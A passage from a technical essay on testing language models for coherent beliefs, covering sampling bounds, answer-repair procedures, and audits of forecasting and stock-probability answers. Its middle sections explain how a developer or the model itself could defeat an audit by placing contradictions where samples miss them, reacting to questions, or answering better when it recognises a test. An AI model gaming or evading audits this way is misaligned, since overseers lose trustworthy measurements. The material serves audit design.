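An auditor can easily estimate a lower bound on the distance for any implication graph. Suppose the auditor asks about 1,000 random statements, compares all the answers using the closure, and finds 30 violated pairs that share no statement. Any repair of the whole table must change at least one answer in each pair, so the smallest repair changes at least 30 of the sampled answers. If the distance is d, the number of sampled answers this repair changes behaves like a binomial count with 1,000 draws and success probability d. The exact binomial limit gives a distance of at least about 2.2%, with 95% confidence. The auditor may search the sample for as many disjoint pairs as possible, because the argument holds for any set of them.

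The estimate can be much too low, because a contradiction counts only if the sample includes both of its statements. If a million statements contain 10,000 separate violated pairs, the distance is 1%. A random sample of 40,000 statements would include about 400 answers that the repair changes, but only about 16 complete pairs. The lower limit would be around 0.025%.

A better method is to divide the statements into disjoint implication pairs beforehand and sample those pairs. On the clinic's questions, the auditor can pair each combination that doesn't include smoking with the same combination plus smoking. If a model violates a share v of these pairs, the distance is at least v/2. The earlier model that treats smoking backwards violates about 94% of them, which gives the earlier figure of 46.9%.

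An auditor who doesn't suspect smoking can test 100 pairs for each of the 30 factors, which takes 6,000 queries. If 94 of the 100 smoking pairs fail, the lower limit on the distance is above 41%, even after dividing the permitted error among the 30 factors.

### Why an upper estimate is harder

To show that a table is nearly coherent, an auditor can find a coherent table that agrees with most of it. This doesn't have to be the closest coherent table, because the original table's distance from coherence is at most the share of answers on which the two differ. The auditor can estimate that share by comparing the tables on random statements. Finding a coherent table that fits well is difficult.

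The distance from coherence is easy to bound when the statements form a ladder. The auditor asks the model about a random sample of statements, chooses the cut between "accept" and "reject" that best fits the answers, and checks it on a fresh sample. If 3 of 1,000 answers in the fresh sample don't fit the cut, the distance is at most 0.77%, at 95% confidence.

For larger problems, Blum and Hu (2018), in *Active Tolerant Testing*, say that finding a table within ε of the best fit takes roughly d/ε² answers. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest group of statements that coherent tables can answer in every possible way. When the rules are implications, d is the size of the largest group in which no statement implies another. It is 1 for a ladder, 5 for five separate ladders, and about 155 million for the clinic, the number of ways to choose 15 factors out of 30. At ε = 10%, the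 formula gives 15.5 billion answers for the clinic, about 14 times the number of statements. Blum and Hu ask whether an auditor could estimate the distance with fewer answers, without finding the table.

Lange and Vasilyan's method needs fewer answers when there are many factors and all combinations count equally. It fits a simple polynomial to the model's answers while keeping it close to a coherent function, repairs any remaining incoherence, and rounds the result to true or false. But at ε = 10%, √n/ε is smaller than n only when there are more than 100 factors, so the method doesn't help the clinic.

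### Repairing answers on request

Another way to get a coherent table is to repair the model's own answers. *Properly learning monotone functions via local correction* (Lange, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) does this by swapping the two answers in a violated pair. If the model accepts "blackbird" and rejects "bird", the repaired table rejects "blackbird" and accepts "bird".

A swap never moves the table further from any coherent table. If the coherent table gives both statements the same answer, the model's table differs from it on one statement before the swap and one after. If the coherent table rejects the first statement and accepts the second, the swap makes both answers match it. The true answers form a coherent table, so the repair can't increase the total number of false answers. But it can make a correct answer false, which matters if some answers are more important than others.

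Making swaps in an arbitrary order could take many rounds, since one swap can create new contradictions. Lange and colleagues start with violated pairs whose statements are far apart. In each round they choose as many of these pairs as they can without using any statement twice, and swap the two answers in each pair. On a ladder of 1,000 statements, the first round leaves no violated pair more than 500 steps apart, and the second leaves none more than 250 apart. This limit keeps halving, so eleven rounds are enough to remove every violation.

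The procedure can answer one question without carrying out these rounds on the whole table. It works out which statement, if any, the repair would match with the one in question in each round, and reads only the answers that this depends on. It uses the same stored random bits every time, so all the repaired answers come from a single coherent table, whatever order people ask in. A chatbot's operator could put such a procedure between the model and its users, who would then see no violated pairs among the statements it covers, except in the rare cases where the procedure fails. The operator wouldn't need to know how incoherent the model was.

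An auditor can also use the repair to estimate d, the original table's distance to coherence. The original and repaired tables differ on at least a share d of the answers, because the repaired table is coherent. They differ on at most 2d, because the repaired table is no further from the nearest coherent table than the original was. If they differ on 8% of a random sample, with a margin of error of two points, the distance is between 3% and 10%. For any implication graph, this gives a tolerant tester that accepts tables within 0.49ε of coherence and rejects ε-far ones.

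The number of queries needed to repair one answer depends on the shape of the graph. If each statement has closure arrows to or from at most Δ others, and the longest chain has h steps, the repair takes about (Δ log N)^(c log h) queries, where c is a constant. This is manageable for short chains with few branches. On a long ladder, every statement is linked to every other, so the method guarantees no fewer queries than reading the whole table. Lange and Vasilyan extend the method to probabilities. Their repair changes the answers by an average of at most twice the smallest average change that would make them coherent, plus a small error that the auditor can reduce by using more queries.

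## Incoherence placed where a sample will miss it

The guarantees so far hold for the worst possible table of answers, even one that somebody designed to defeat the auditor. But the proofs assume that the answers stay fixed during the audit, and that whoever chose them didn't know the auditor's random draws. They also take for granted that the auditor samples the statements that matter. An opponent can exploit each of these assumptions. The opponent may be a developer who wants a good result, or the model itself, and how much harm it can do depends on what it knows and when it can act:

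- A blind opponent fixes every answer before the audit, without knowing the random draws.
- An informed opponent knows which statements the auditor seldom samples, and puts the contradictions there.
- A reactive opponent changes or withholds answers while the audit is under way.

### Why the draws must stay secret

The theorems already cover a blind opponent, who may know the tester's program but must choose the table without knowing the random draws. In the proof for the √N tester, the table and its disjoint violated pairs are fixed before the draws. Every probability in the proof comes from those draws, so the result holds for any table.

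Whoever chooses the answers must not know which statements the tester will sample. Suppose a million statements form 500,000 separate implication pairs, and the tester will ask about 40,000 of the statements. An opponent who has the list of those 40,000 can answer coherently in every pair that includes one of them, then accept the first statement and reject the second in every other pair. At least 460,000 pairs are then violated, so at least 46% of the million answers would have to change to become coherent, yet the tester is certain to pass them.

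A guessable random seed creates a similar problem. A four-digit seed allows only 10,000 possible audits, which at 299 pairs each cover fewer than 3 million pairs. In a collection of 5 million separate pairs, the opponent can keep all of those coherent and make the other 2 million incoherent. Publishing the seed lets outsiders confirm that the auditor dropped no pairs, but the auditor should publish it only after the model has answered.

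### Contradictions in neglected regions

Suppose all of a model's contradictions lie in a region that each of the auditor's draws has probability p of hitting. Then m independent checks all miss the region with probability (1 − p)^m, or about e^(−pm). In the earlier example, a model contradicted itself only about drug interactions, which made up 0.5% of the pairs. An audit of 299 checks draws none of those pairs 22% of the time. If they made up 0.1% of the pairs, it would miss them 74% of the time, and at 0.01%, 97% of the time. By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 3/p checks for a 95% chance of reaching the region at least once.

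A rule that treats all statements alike can leave the most important ones almost unchecked. Most of the clinic's patients may have three risk factors or fewer, but the edge tester compares two combinations of that size only about once in 1.2 million checks. The 448 checks that were enough for the whole table have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of including one such comparison.

Distribution-free testing addresses this by changing how distance is measured. Each statement gets a weight, such as the probability that a user asks about it, and the distance is the smallest total weight of answers that must change to make the answers coherent. The tester isn't given the weights, but it can draw random statements according to them, for example from a log of users' questions, and it can also query the model on statements it chooses. Its guarantee must hold for all possible weights. An opponent then gains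 little by hiding contradictions in statements users seldom ask about, because those statements have little weight.

Not knowing the weights can greatly increase the number of queries needed. In their paper on testers that may abstain, Chen and colleagues report that for tables with n factors, about √n queries are enough if all combinations count equally, but the number grows exponentially with n if the weights are unknown. Checking beforehand that the weights are equal doesn't help, because that also takes exponentially many samples. Simpler properties need fewer queries. Suppose a model's answers should follow a single "and" rule, such as "eligible if over 18, resident and not already insured". A distribution-free tester needs about n^(1/3) queries to test for a rule of this form. If the tester may abstain when the weights are unequal, the number doesn't depend on n.

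A sample-based tester has to reach a verdict from a random list of statements and the model's answers, without choosing any of the questions. The √N tester can already work this way if all statements count equally. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020) show in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* that when the weights are unknown, about √N/ε entries are enough for any implication graph, compared with √(N/ε) for equal weights. At ε = 1%, that is ten times as many, ignoring constants. Several other kinds of rule are less favourable than implications, and they prove that testing these from such a list takes almost as many entries as learning a good approximation of the whole table.

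Extra samples are needed when contradictions are spread thinly over questions that users seldom ask. Suppose a million statements form 500,000 separate pairs, and the model contradicts itself on every pair, but 98% of users' questions concern a few other statements, which the model answers coherently. The remaining 2% are spread evenly over the million, so the weighted distance is 1%. A log must contain about 122,000 questions, including about 2,450 from the million, to have a 95% chance of containing both members of some pair. An auditor who can also question the model has the same chance of finding a contradiction after drawing 149 statements from the log and asking about the other member of each pair.

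The gap is also large for the clinic's questions. *Testing monotonicity* gave a sample-based tester for n factors, which needs about √(2ⁿ/ε) samples according to *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Sample-Based Testing and Learning of k-Monotone Functions* (2023). For 30 factors and ε = 10%, that is roughly 104,000 samples, ignoring constants, while the edge tester needs 896 questions.

A random log has the advantage that whoever supplies the answers can't tell from it which rules the auditor will check. *Trading query complexity for sample-based testing and multi-testing scalability* (Fischer, Lachish and Vasudev, 2015) proves that any non-adaptive tester that asks a constant number of questions has a sample-based version, though the number of samples grows as N raised to some power below 1. The auditor can therefore use one log to test many different rules.

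### Refusals and "don't know"

Unanswered questions can also hide a model's contradictions. *Erasure-Resilient Property Testing* (Dixit, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2016) studies tables of answers in which an opponent has erased up to a fraction α of the entries before the test begins. The tester discovers that an entry is missing only when it queries that entry. It must accept if the gaps can be filled so that the table is coherent, and reject if, however they are filled, at least a fraction ε of the remaining answers would have to change.

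This fits refusals well if the model refuses the same questions every time. Any answers with no violated pair in the closure extend to a coherent table, so the auditor can drop the refused statements and test the rest. Dixit and colleagues show that when a fraction α of the statements is refused, the √N tester needs at most about 1/(1 − α) times as many questions. If a model refuses 20% of a million statements, 21,600 random questions are as effective as 17,300 would be with no refusals.

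Testers that rely on particular statements can fail completely if the model refuses to answer even one of them. On the city ladder, where the model rejects the lower half and accepts the upper half, half of all binary searches expose the problem at once, by comparing a statement with the middle one, "more than 500 thousand". If the model refuses to answer that one and the search skips it, every later comparison stays within one half of the ladder, where all the answers agree. The search then misses the incoherence because of one refusal in a thousand, even though almost half the answers would have to change to make the table coherent.

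Dixit and colleagues fix this by making the search unpredictable. At each step, the tester picks random statements from the current stretch until the model answers one, then uses that one for the comparison. Two statements that pass still can't conflict, for the same reason as before. A search might waste many questions in a stretch where nearly all the answers are missing, but the tester is less likely to search there because its target is a random answered statement, which is more likely to lie in a stretch with many answers. The total number of questions stays proportional to (log N)/(ε(1 − α)).

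With many factors, even a modest share of refusals can hide contradictions from the edge tester. Suppose the clinic's model refuses every combination with exactly 15 of the 30 factors, which is 14% of the total. It calls everyone with fewer factors high-risk and everyone with more low-risk. Half its answers would have to change to make it coherent, but the edge tester never finds a contradiction, because adding one factor can't take a patient from 14 factors to 16. Dixit and colleagues prove a guarantee for testers of this type only when refusals are very rare. For 30 factors and ε = 10%, the guarantee applies only if the model refuses at most one question in 291,000.

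An auditor could get past the gap in this example by adding two factors at once, but other gaps are harder. *Testing forbidden order-pattern properties on hypergrids* (2025) reports a proof by Pallavoor and colleagues that a fixed list of questions can need about 2^(n^(1/4)) entries even when the missing share is only on the order of ε/n^(1/4).

The theorems are also lenient about "I don't know" answers. If a model accepts "this animal is a blackbird" but says it doesn't know whether the animal is a bird, it has not contradicted itself, because changing "I don't know" to "true" makes its answers coherent. But it has failed to draw an obvious conclusion, and an auditor may want to count such cases separately.

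Refusals also limit what a clean result shows. Suppose 299 checks produce no contradictions, but the model refuses to answer at least one of the two questions in 30 of them. The 269 answered checks show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1.1% among checks the model answers. If the refused checks could contain contradictions, the auditor can say only that failures and refusals together make up less than about 13.4% of checks.

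### Answers that change during the audit

An opponent that reacts to the tester's questions is even more dangerous. *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma, 2021) studies an opponent that must answer each question truthfully but can then erase up to t answers, including those to related questions. The opponent knows the whole table, the tester's program and every question so far, but not the tester's future coin tosses.

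Kalemaj and colleagues prove that one erasure per question is enough to make it impossible to test whether a ladder of numbers is in order. Their argument also works for true-or-false answers on separate implication pairs. The opponent fills in each pair at random in one of two ways:

- In a coherent table, the two answers are "true, true", "false, true" or "false, false", each with probability 1/3.
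- In an incoherent table, they are "true, false" with probability 1/3 and "false, true" with probability 2/3. About a third of the pairs are violated, so about a sixth of the answers have to change.

Whenever the tester asks about one statement in a pair, the opponent erases the other, so the tester never sees both answers. In both kinds of table, the first statement of a pair is true one time in three and the second two times in three, so the tester cannot tell the two kinds apart, however many questions it asks.

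A chatbot that remembers the conversation can have the same effect without any intention to deceive. Once it has accepted "blackbird", it may accept "bird" only to be consistent with that answer, even though it would have rejected "bird" if asked separately. Starting a new conversation for each question prevents this, unless the company running the chatbot links the conversations in a way users can't see.

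Some properties can still be tested when answers are erased, because they are violated in many places. In a true-or-false ladder that is far from coherent, many accepted statements each conflict with many rejected ones, so erasing one answer leaves plenty of other conflicts. Kalemaj and colleagues show that if the ladder is long, about 1/ε random questions are still enough, or about √r/ε if the answers take r different values.

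The linearity test needs a redesign, because an opponent who has seen the questions about x and y can erase the answer for x + y. For functions on strings of bits, Kalemaj and colleagues first ask about a reserve of random inputs and then about the sum of a randomly chosen even number of them. If the function is ε-far from linear, a random sum of this kind exposes it with probability at least ε, just as the original check does. A reserve of 20 inputs gives 184,756 ways to choose ten to add together. An opponent who erases 1,000 answers after each question can spoil at most 20,000 of these sums, or about 11%, before the last question. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of questions to about 1/ε or log t, whichever is larger, where t is the number of answers erased after each question. Earlier lower bounds, including one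 by Kalemaj and colleagues, show that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Kelman, Meir and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations*, extended the result from strings of bits to all finite groups and identified what makes a tester safe. Each question has to be hard to predict from the earlier ones, even if it looks random by itself. The original linearity test doesn't meet this requirement, because x + y is as random as x and y but anyone who has seen x and y can predict it. A tester that is unlikely to meet any erased answer is also safe against an opponent who alters answers instead, since it is equally unlikely to meet an altered one.

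Implication pairs are a poor fit for this requirement. If a statement is linked to ten others, an opponent who can alter ten answers per question can spoil all ten pairs. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues found that an opponent who can save up erasures needs only a number per question proportional to ε to defeat the test on a ladder of numbers. A tester typically asks about 1/ε statements before it reaches one that belongs to a contradiction, and by then the opponent has saved an erasure for the other statement in that contradiction.

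It works much better to ask both questions before the opponent can react. With questions in batches of two, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues test a ladder of numbers with about (log N)/ε questions, as many as when nobody interferes. They compare statements whose distance apart is a random power of two. The test can withstand a number of changes between batches that grows almost in proportion to N. The table shows how the number of questions depends on the opponent, leaving out constants and assuming a large collection:

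| What the auditor tests | Answers stay fixed | One erasure after each question | One erasure after every two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder with true-or-false answers | 1/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Ladder with numerical answers | (log N)/ε | impossible | (log N)/ε |
| Separate implication pairs | 1/ε | impossible | 1/ε |
| Linearity | 1/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |

For a chatbot, a batch means two questions asked at the same time in separate conversations. If both were in one message, the model could make its answers agree.

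### Hiding the audit among other questions

Companies sometimes react to audits. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found. This gave a false impression of compliance and saved Meta the cost of vetting advertisements systematically.

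Godinot and colleagues consider a fairness audit that compares how often a model approves people from two groups, with 200 people in each. If the gap between the approval rates is one percentage point above the limit, a company that knows the questions has to change only two of the 400 answers to pass. A consistency audit is just as vulnerable, because the company can remove each isolated contradiction in the sample by changing one answer.

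Their remedy is to make the company answer a larger set of questions, say 2,000, and commit to the answers with a cryptographic digest that would expose any later change. The auditor then reads 400 of them using private information retrieval, a technique for looking up database entries without the database's owner learning which ones.

Hiding the sample doesn't by itself force the company to change a larger share of its answers. Closing the same gap takes 10 changes among 2,000 answers, the same 0.5% as before. But a company that does only this will fail about half the time, because the gap in a random sample can come out slightly too high. With the method that Godinot and colleagues analyse, a company can pass with 95% probability by changing about 220 answers. They prove only that this many changes are sufficient, so a company might manage with fewer. Suppose the auditor plants five questions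 whose true answers are known, and each has an 80% chance of going unrecognised by the company. The chance of catching the manipulation is then 2% if the company changes 10 answers and 37% if it changes 220.

For a belief audit, the commitment matters more than the extra changes. A company that has committed to all its answers can't change them in response to questions, so it becomes a blind opponent instead of a reactive one, and the original theorems apply again. A million true-or-false answers take up 122 kilobytes. Godinot and colleagues report that each private lookup in a database of about that size takes 1.1 milliseconds, so an auditor could read 17,300 answers in 19 seconds. The clinic's billion answers fill 128 megabytes, and the edge tester's 896 lookups would take 25 seconds. Most of the computation goes into running the model a billion times to produce the table.

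A commitment doesn't show that users get the committed answers. The company could repair its table before committing to it and leave the public model unchanged. An auditor can check for this by anonymously asking the public service some of the same questions. If the company has changed at least 1% of the answers, comparing 299 random ones has a 95% chance of revealing a difference. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) argues that regulators need more than the ability to ask questions, because a company with a large enough model can game such an audit without losing much accuracy.

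### Whether a trained model is an opponent

Assuming worst-case placement may seem too harsh for a model that nobody has trained to deceive. Its ordinary mistakes come from its training, which has no connection with the auditor's random draws. At first sight, then, the model is at most as bad as an opponent who places incoherence without seeing the draws, and probably much milder.

Ordinary mistakes cluster by topic and wording. The probes that Herrmann and Levinstein described lost much of their accuracy when the test set included negated sentences. An auditor who rarely samples negated sentences could likewise miss most of a model's contradictions. If each check has probability p of finding a contradiction, the chance that m independent checks all miss is (1 − p)^m, whether the contradictions arose by accident or by design. Sampling each topic and form of wording separately is a better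 defence than adding more of the usual checks.

Training against known checks makes the problem worse. It can remove the contradictions that those checks cover and leave others where the auditor seldom looks, much as Meta's deletions removed scams only from the searches that regulators ran. This can happen even if the developer sincerely wants a coherent model.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that some of their models recognised safety tests as tests and tended to behave better when they did. Researchers have also shown that a model can have behaviour that neither testing nor inspection reliably reveals.

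If a model answers more carefully when it recognises a consistency check, an audit will underestimate how often it contradicts itself in ordinary use. Suppose it contradicts itself on 5% of pairs in ordinary use, but recognises 90% of the auditor's checks and answers those coherently. The auditor then sees a failure rate of 0.5%, and there is a 22% chance that all 299 checks pass. If the model recognised none of the checks, all 299 would pass in about two of every ten million audits. Two bare questions about blackbirds and birds, asked one after the other, look very little like ordinary use. The model is less likely to recognise a check if the auditor takes the questions from real conversations and asks the two questions in each pair in separate conversations.

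## What audits of language models have found

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that a language model granted bail to one defendant only after they added a crime to the defendant's record. They also found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke simple rules, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.

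One case like this doesn't show how common such cases are. Later audits count failures over a fixed set of checks, so we can work out which conclusions their samples support.

### Ten rules for forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' forecasts of future events, such as who will win an election, followed ten consistency rules. For each rule, they used 200 groups of related questions based on forecasting websites and 300 based on news articles. GPT-4o wrote the related questions, and a language model then removed any groups that didn't fit the rule. The model under test answered each question separately.

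A check fails if a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 in an automated market that starts from the model's probabilities and adjusts its prices as the bettor trades. Probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite are just enough to fail. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.1 away from 1, but they allow a profit of about 0.057, because errors near 0 and 1 yield larger profits in this market. The sure loss, which other audits report, is 0.05 for both pairs, so it is not comparable with these profits.

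OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the best reasoning models at the time. These are its failure rates for five of the ten rules:

| Rule | Forecasting websites (200 groups) | News articles (300 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, B is at least as probable as A | 27% | 18% |
| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 24% | 23% |
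| A, times B given A, equals "A and B" | 41% | 66% |

For the forecasting websites, 54 of 200 implication pairs (27%) failed. If the pairs were independent random draws, the exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be 21% to 34%. For the news articles, it would be 14% to 23%.

These limits apply only to pairs produced by the same procedure. We can't calculate a distance to coherence from them, because the audit does not define a larger collection of statements or its implication graph. If no two of the 54 failed pairs share a question, at least 54 of the 400 answers (13.5%) have to change. The number could be higher, because answers in different pairs might also conflict, and the audit did not compare them.

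Many of the implication failures may come from wording. Suppose both statements in a pair are equally probable, and the model's answers to them differ as often as its answers to two wordings of one question. The first statement would get the higher probability in half of those cases, so about 28% of the pairs from forecasting websites would fail, which is almost exactly the observed rate. In many real pairs the second statement is clearly more probable, which should make failures rarer, so o1-mini may have some trouble with implications too. But an auditor can't tell how much without comparing the two failure rates.

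Paleka and colleagues also asked whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, and left out forecasters that did worse than answering 0.5 every time. Among the rest, the average betting profit correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated less with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38.

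The correlation depended heavily on the rule. For the conditional rule in the table's last row, it was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions, but for implications it was only 0.51 and 0.21. For negation it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke the rule more badly tended to be slightly more accurate. The number of forecasters was small, and some of the correlation arises because better models tend to do better at both tasks.

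### Betting on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models in the audit that supplied the earlier stock example of a sure loss. They picked 50 trading days in late 2025 at random and two stocks for each day, which gives 100 stock-days. Each prompt listed the stock's 60 previous daily returns and asked for the probability of one of the 14 events for the next day. The model answered each question in a separate session.

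Most of the answers (345,500) came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The other 14 models each answered 1,400 questions once. All the answers concern the same 50 dates, so their number makes the sample look larger than it is.

GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average sure loss, 0.0021, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0015 to 0.0027. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.199, so making its answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on a typical stock-day. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed detectably in sure loss but only 32 in Brier score.

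GPT-OSS-120B had a sure loss of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days. If the stock-days were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 38% to 58%. If the two stocks on each date always gave the same result, the sample would effectively contain only 50 cases, and the interval would be wider, from 34% to 63%.

Again, the sure loss doesn't show how far the answers are from coherence, because removing a loss of 0.001 might require changing one of the 14 answers or most of them. The dates and stocks were chosen at random within a fixed subject, so the interval can't be applied to what these models say about medicine or history.

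The earlier stock example suggests that some of the incoherence comes from miscounting. The model's three probabilities were 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, rounded to four decimal places. It had apparently counted how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range, and got 49 for the combined range instead of 47. Miscounting one return in such a sum produces a sure loss of 0.0056. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with 60 numbers to count, so errors on them probably have other causes.

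The sure loss was higher when there was no chance of knowing the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar asked about the stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, and the average sure losses were between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day. The coherence of those forecasts can be measured immediately, before anyone can score their accuracy.

The audit also found more incoherence among events with more logical links. Adding questions about both stocks together, such as "stock A falls sharply and stock B rises sharply", raised the average sure loss by 0.0024. Adding statements can never lower the sure loss, so some increase is unsurprising. The researchers therefore compared two sets of eight events with different links. The first included all four joint events whose probabilities should add up to that of a single event about one stock. The second spread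 out its joint events instead of including all four. The first set's sure loss was 0.001 higher. In a version with two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021.

However, answers to the linked sets must satisfy one more equation, so a model that made errors of the same size on every question would also tend to have a higher sure loss on the linked sets. Auditors can therefore use the result to identify questions that expose incoherence, but it doesn't prove that models make larger errors on linked events.

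### How the question is asked

Andrews and Sarkar kept the 14 events fixed and changed the prompt. For GPT-OSS-120B, the effects were:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the average sure loss |
|---|---|
| Ask about all 14 events at once | Falls almost to zero |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Falls |
| Add the share of past returns in each range | Falls |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Rises |
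| Name the company | Rises a little |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Rises a lot |
| Tell the model to count past returns, then use judgment | Rises a lot |

Irrelevant remarks also had large effects. The researchers tried seven, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and at least six raised the sure loss significantly. The worst increased it about tenfold. Two of the most harmful were a remark that the user felt optimistic and one that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70%.

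A small shift in the answers is enough to do this. Suppose the 14 answers start out coherent, and the remark about 70% moves each of them 5% of the way towards 0.7. The probabilities of the four ranges then add up to 1.09, and the sure loss is 0.0225, more than ten times the original average.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found that models are much more coherent when they can see their other answers. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on ten scenarios for each of three rules, covering negation, implication and rewording. When the questions were asked in separate chats, the failure rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, but 80% that it would control at least 75%. When the questions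 were asked in a single conversation, Gemini failed three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma failed one.

Thirty scenarios are enough to show a large difference, but too few to measure small failure rates. Even if we treat the scenarios as a random sample, the exact confidence interval for the failure rate is 2% to 27% for Gemini and 0.1% to 17% for Gemma.

The rates above 50% also need careful interpretation. Each implication scenario has six thresholds, which make 15 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order fails the whole scenario. If half the scenarios fail, as few as 3% of pairs could be in the wrong order. Any difference counts, however small, and the model answers each question only once, with some randomness. At least one label is also questionable. The study treats "courts block" and "courts strike down" a set of postal voting restrictions as the same event, but a court can block a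 rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen's probabilities of 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down are therefore coherent, although the study lists them as a violation.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but lack a set of beliefs that persists from one chat to the next. The result for all 14 stock events fits this conclusion. But answers given in one conversation show only whether a model can make its answers agree when they appear together. Users who ask related questions in separate chats may still get contradictory answers.

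The share of the incoherence that is random differs between audits. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of the stock questions, so averaging over the runs made little difference. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found much more variation when they asked four models for the probability of a diagnosis. They used 200 cases from each of four medical datasets and repeated each question five times. With GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.09.

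The difference may come from the tasks, since a model can reach the same number every time by counting past returns but has nothing similar to count in a medical case. If o1-mini's forecasts varied as much as GPT-5's diagnoses, two answers to exactly the same question would differ by 0.1 or more about 43% of the time. In that case, much of o1-mini's 56% failure rate on reworded questions could be random variation.

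Yamin and colleagues also changed the instructions. Telling GPT-5 that its probabilities would be scored by squared error shifted its five-run averages by 0.07, only slightly more than the 0.056 expected from random variation. The same instruction shifted Llama 4 Scout's averages by 0.22, when random variation would explain only about 0.06. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning changed their answers more, by 0.14 for GPT-5 and 0.27 for Llama. An auditor could therefore get quite different tables of probabilities from one of these models by wording the instructions in different but reasonable ways.

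Even repeating one question can change a model's answers systematically. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities form a martingale, meaning that its current probability for an answer equals the average of its possible next probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40%. If the probability of A would rise to 80% after the model sees itself choose A and fall to 30% after it sees itself choose B, the average is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which matches the current probability. If it would fall only to 50% after B, the average is 68%, so the probability of A drifts upward.

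The researchers had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. Their answer probabilities drifted at first, then settled into a coherent pattern. The probabilities settled faster when the prompt already contained some answers, and also after further training. Ordinary users usually see only a model's first answer, which comes before the probabilities have settled.

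Dragonevskiy gives one reason why wording should matter. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim, and half from an author with a different style who denies it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will treat the style of a question as evidence about which author's text comes next. It might give the claim a probability of 0.6 in one style and 0.4 in the other. A bettor can then buy half a ticket on the claim at 0.4 and sell half at 0.6, for a guaranteed profit of 0.1. More data or a larger model would not remove this incoherence, because the probabilities are already correct predictions of the text.

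### Millions of pairs from a few thousand statements

Dies and colleagues used probes to read probabilities from inside each model. They checked almost 30 million pairs across 12 models and three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. For every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent.

Exact coherence is a demanding test here because each statement can be true, false or neither. Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.01 that P is "neither" and 0.02 that x is false. Coherence then requires the probability that "given x, P" is "neither" to be between 0.02 and 0.03. The changes needed for coherence were usually small. For the typical model, the median root-mean-square change was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words.

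Dies and colleagues describe the test as pairwise, so repairing the whole table might require larger changes. The number of pairs also overstates the independent evidence. For the smallest Llama model, 768,512 city pairs came from only 1,217 statements. Each statement the model believes appears in more than a thousand pairs, so one bad reading can distort many of them.

The study mainly examines stability, defined as the share of other statements that leave a belief intact when the model takes them as given. To test whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers asked models whether statements were true, then challenged them three times with questions like "Are you sure about that?". Among beliefs that started with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference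 was entirely above zero in only 11 of them.

### Whether models act on their probabilities

A model could state coherent probabilities but ignore them when it makes decisions. Yamin and colleagues tested this by asking for a probability and a diagnosis in separate conversations. If a model gives each patient in a large group a 30% probability of heart disease, but diagnoses it more often in those who have it, the model must be diagnosing with information that its stated probabilities don't reflect.

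They found this pattern in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, but its size varied a lot. Knowing a patient's true condition as well as the stated probability improved predictions of the model's decision by up to 23% in some combinations and not at all in others. Part of the effect could come from the model responding to other details of a case, such as the patient's age. After the researchers controlled for those details, the improvement was still statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations.

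In other respects the decisions did follow the probabilities. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models almost always chose "yes" more often as the stated probability rose. The exception was Llama on the diabetes cases, where in half the comparisons it chose "yes" significantly less often as the probability rose. Reversals were more common when the options included making no diagnosis.

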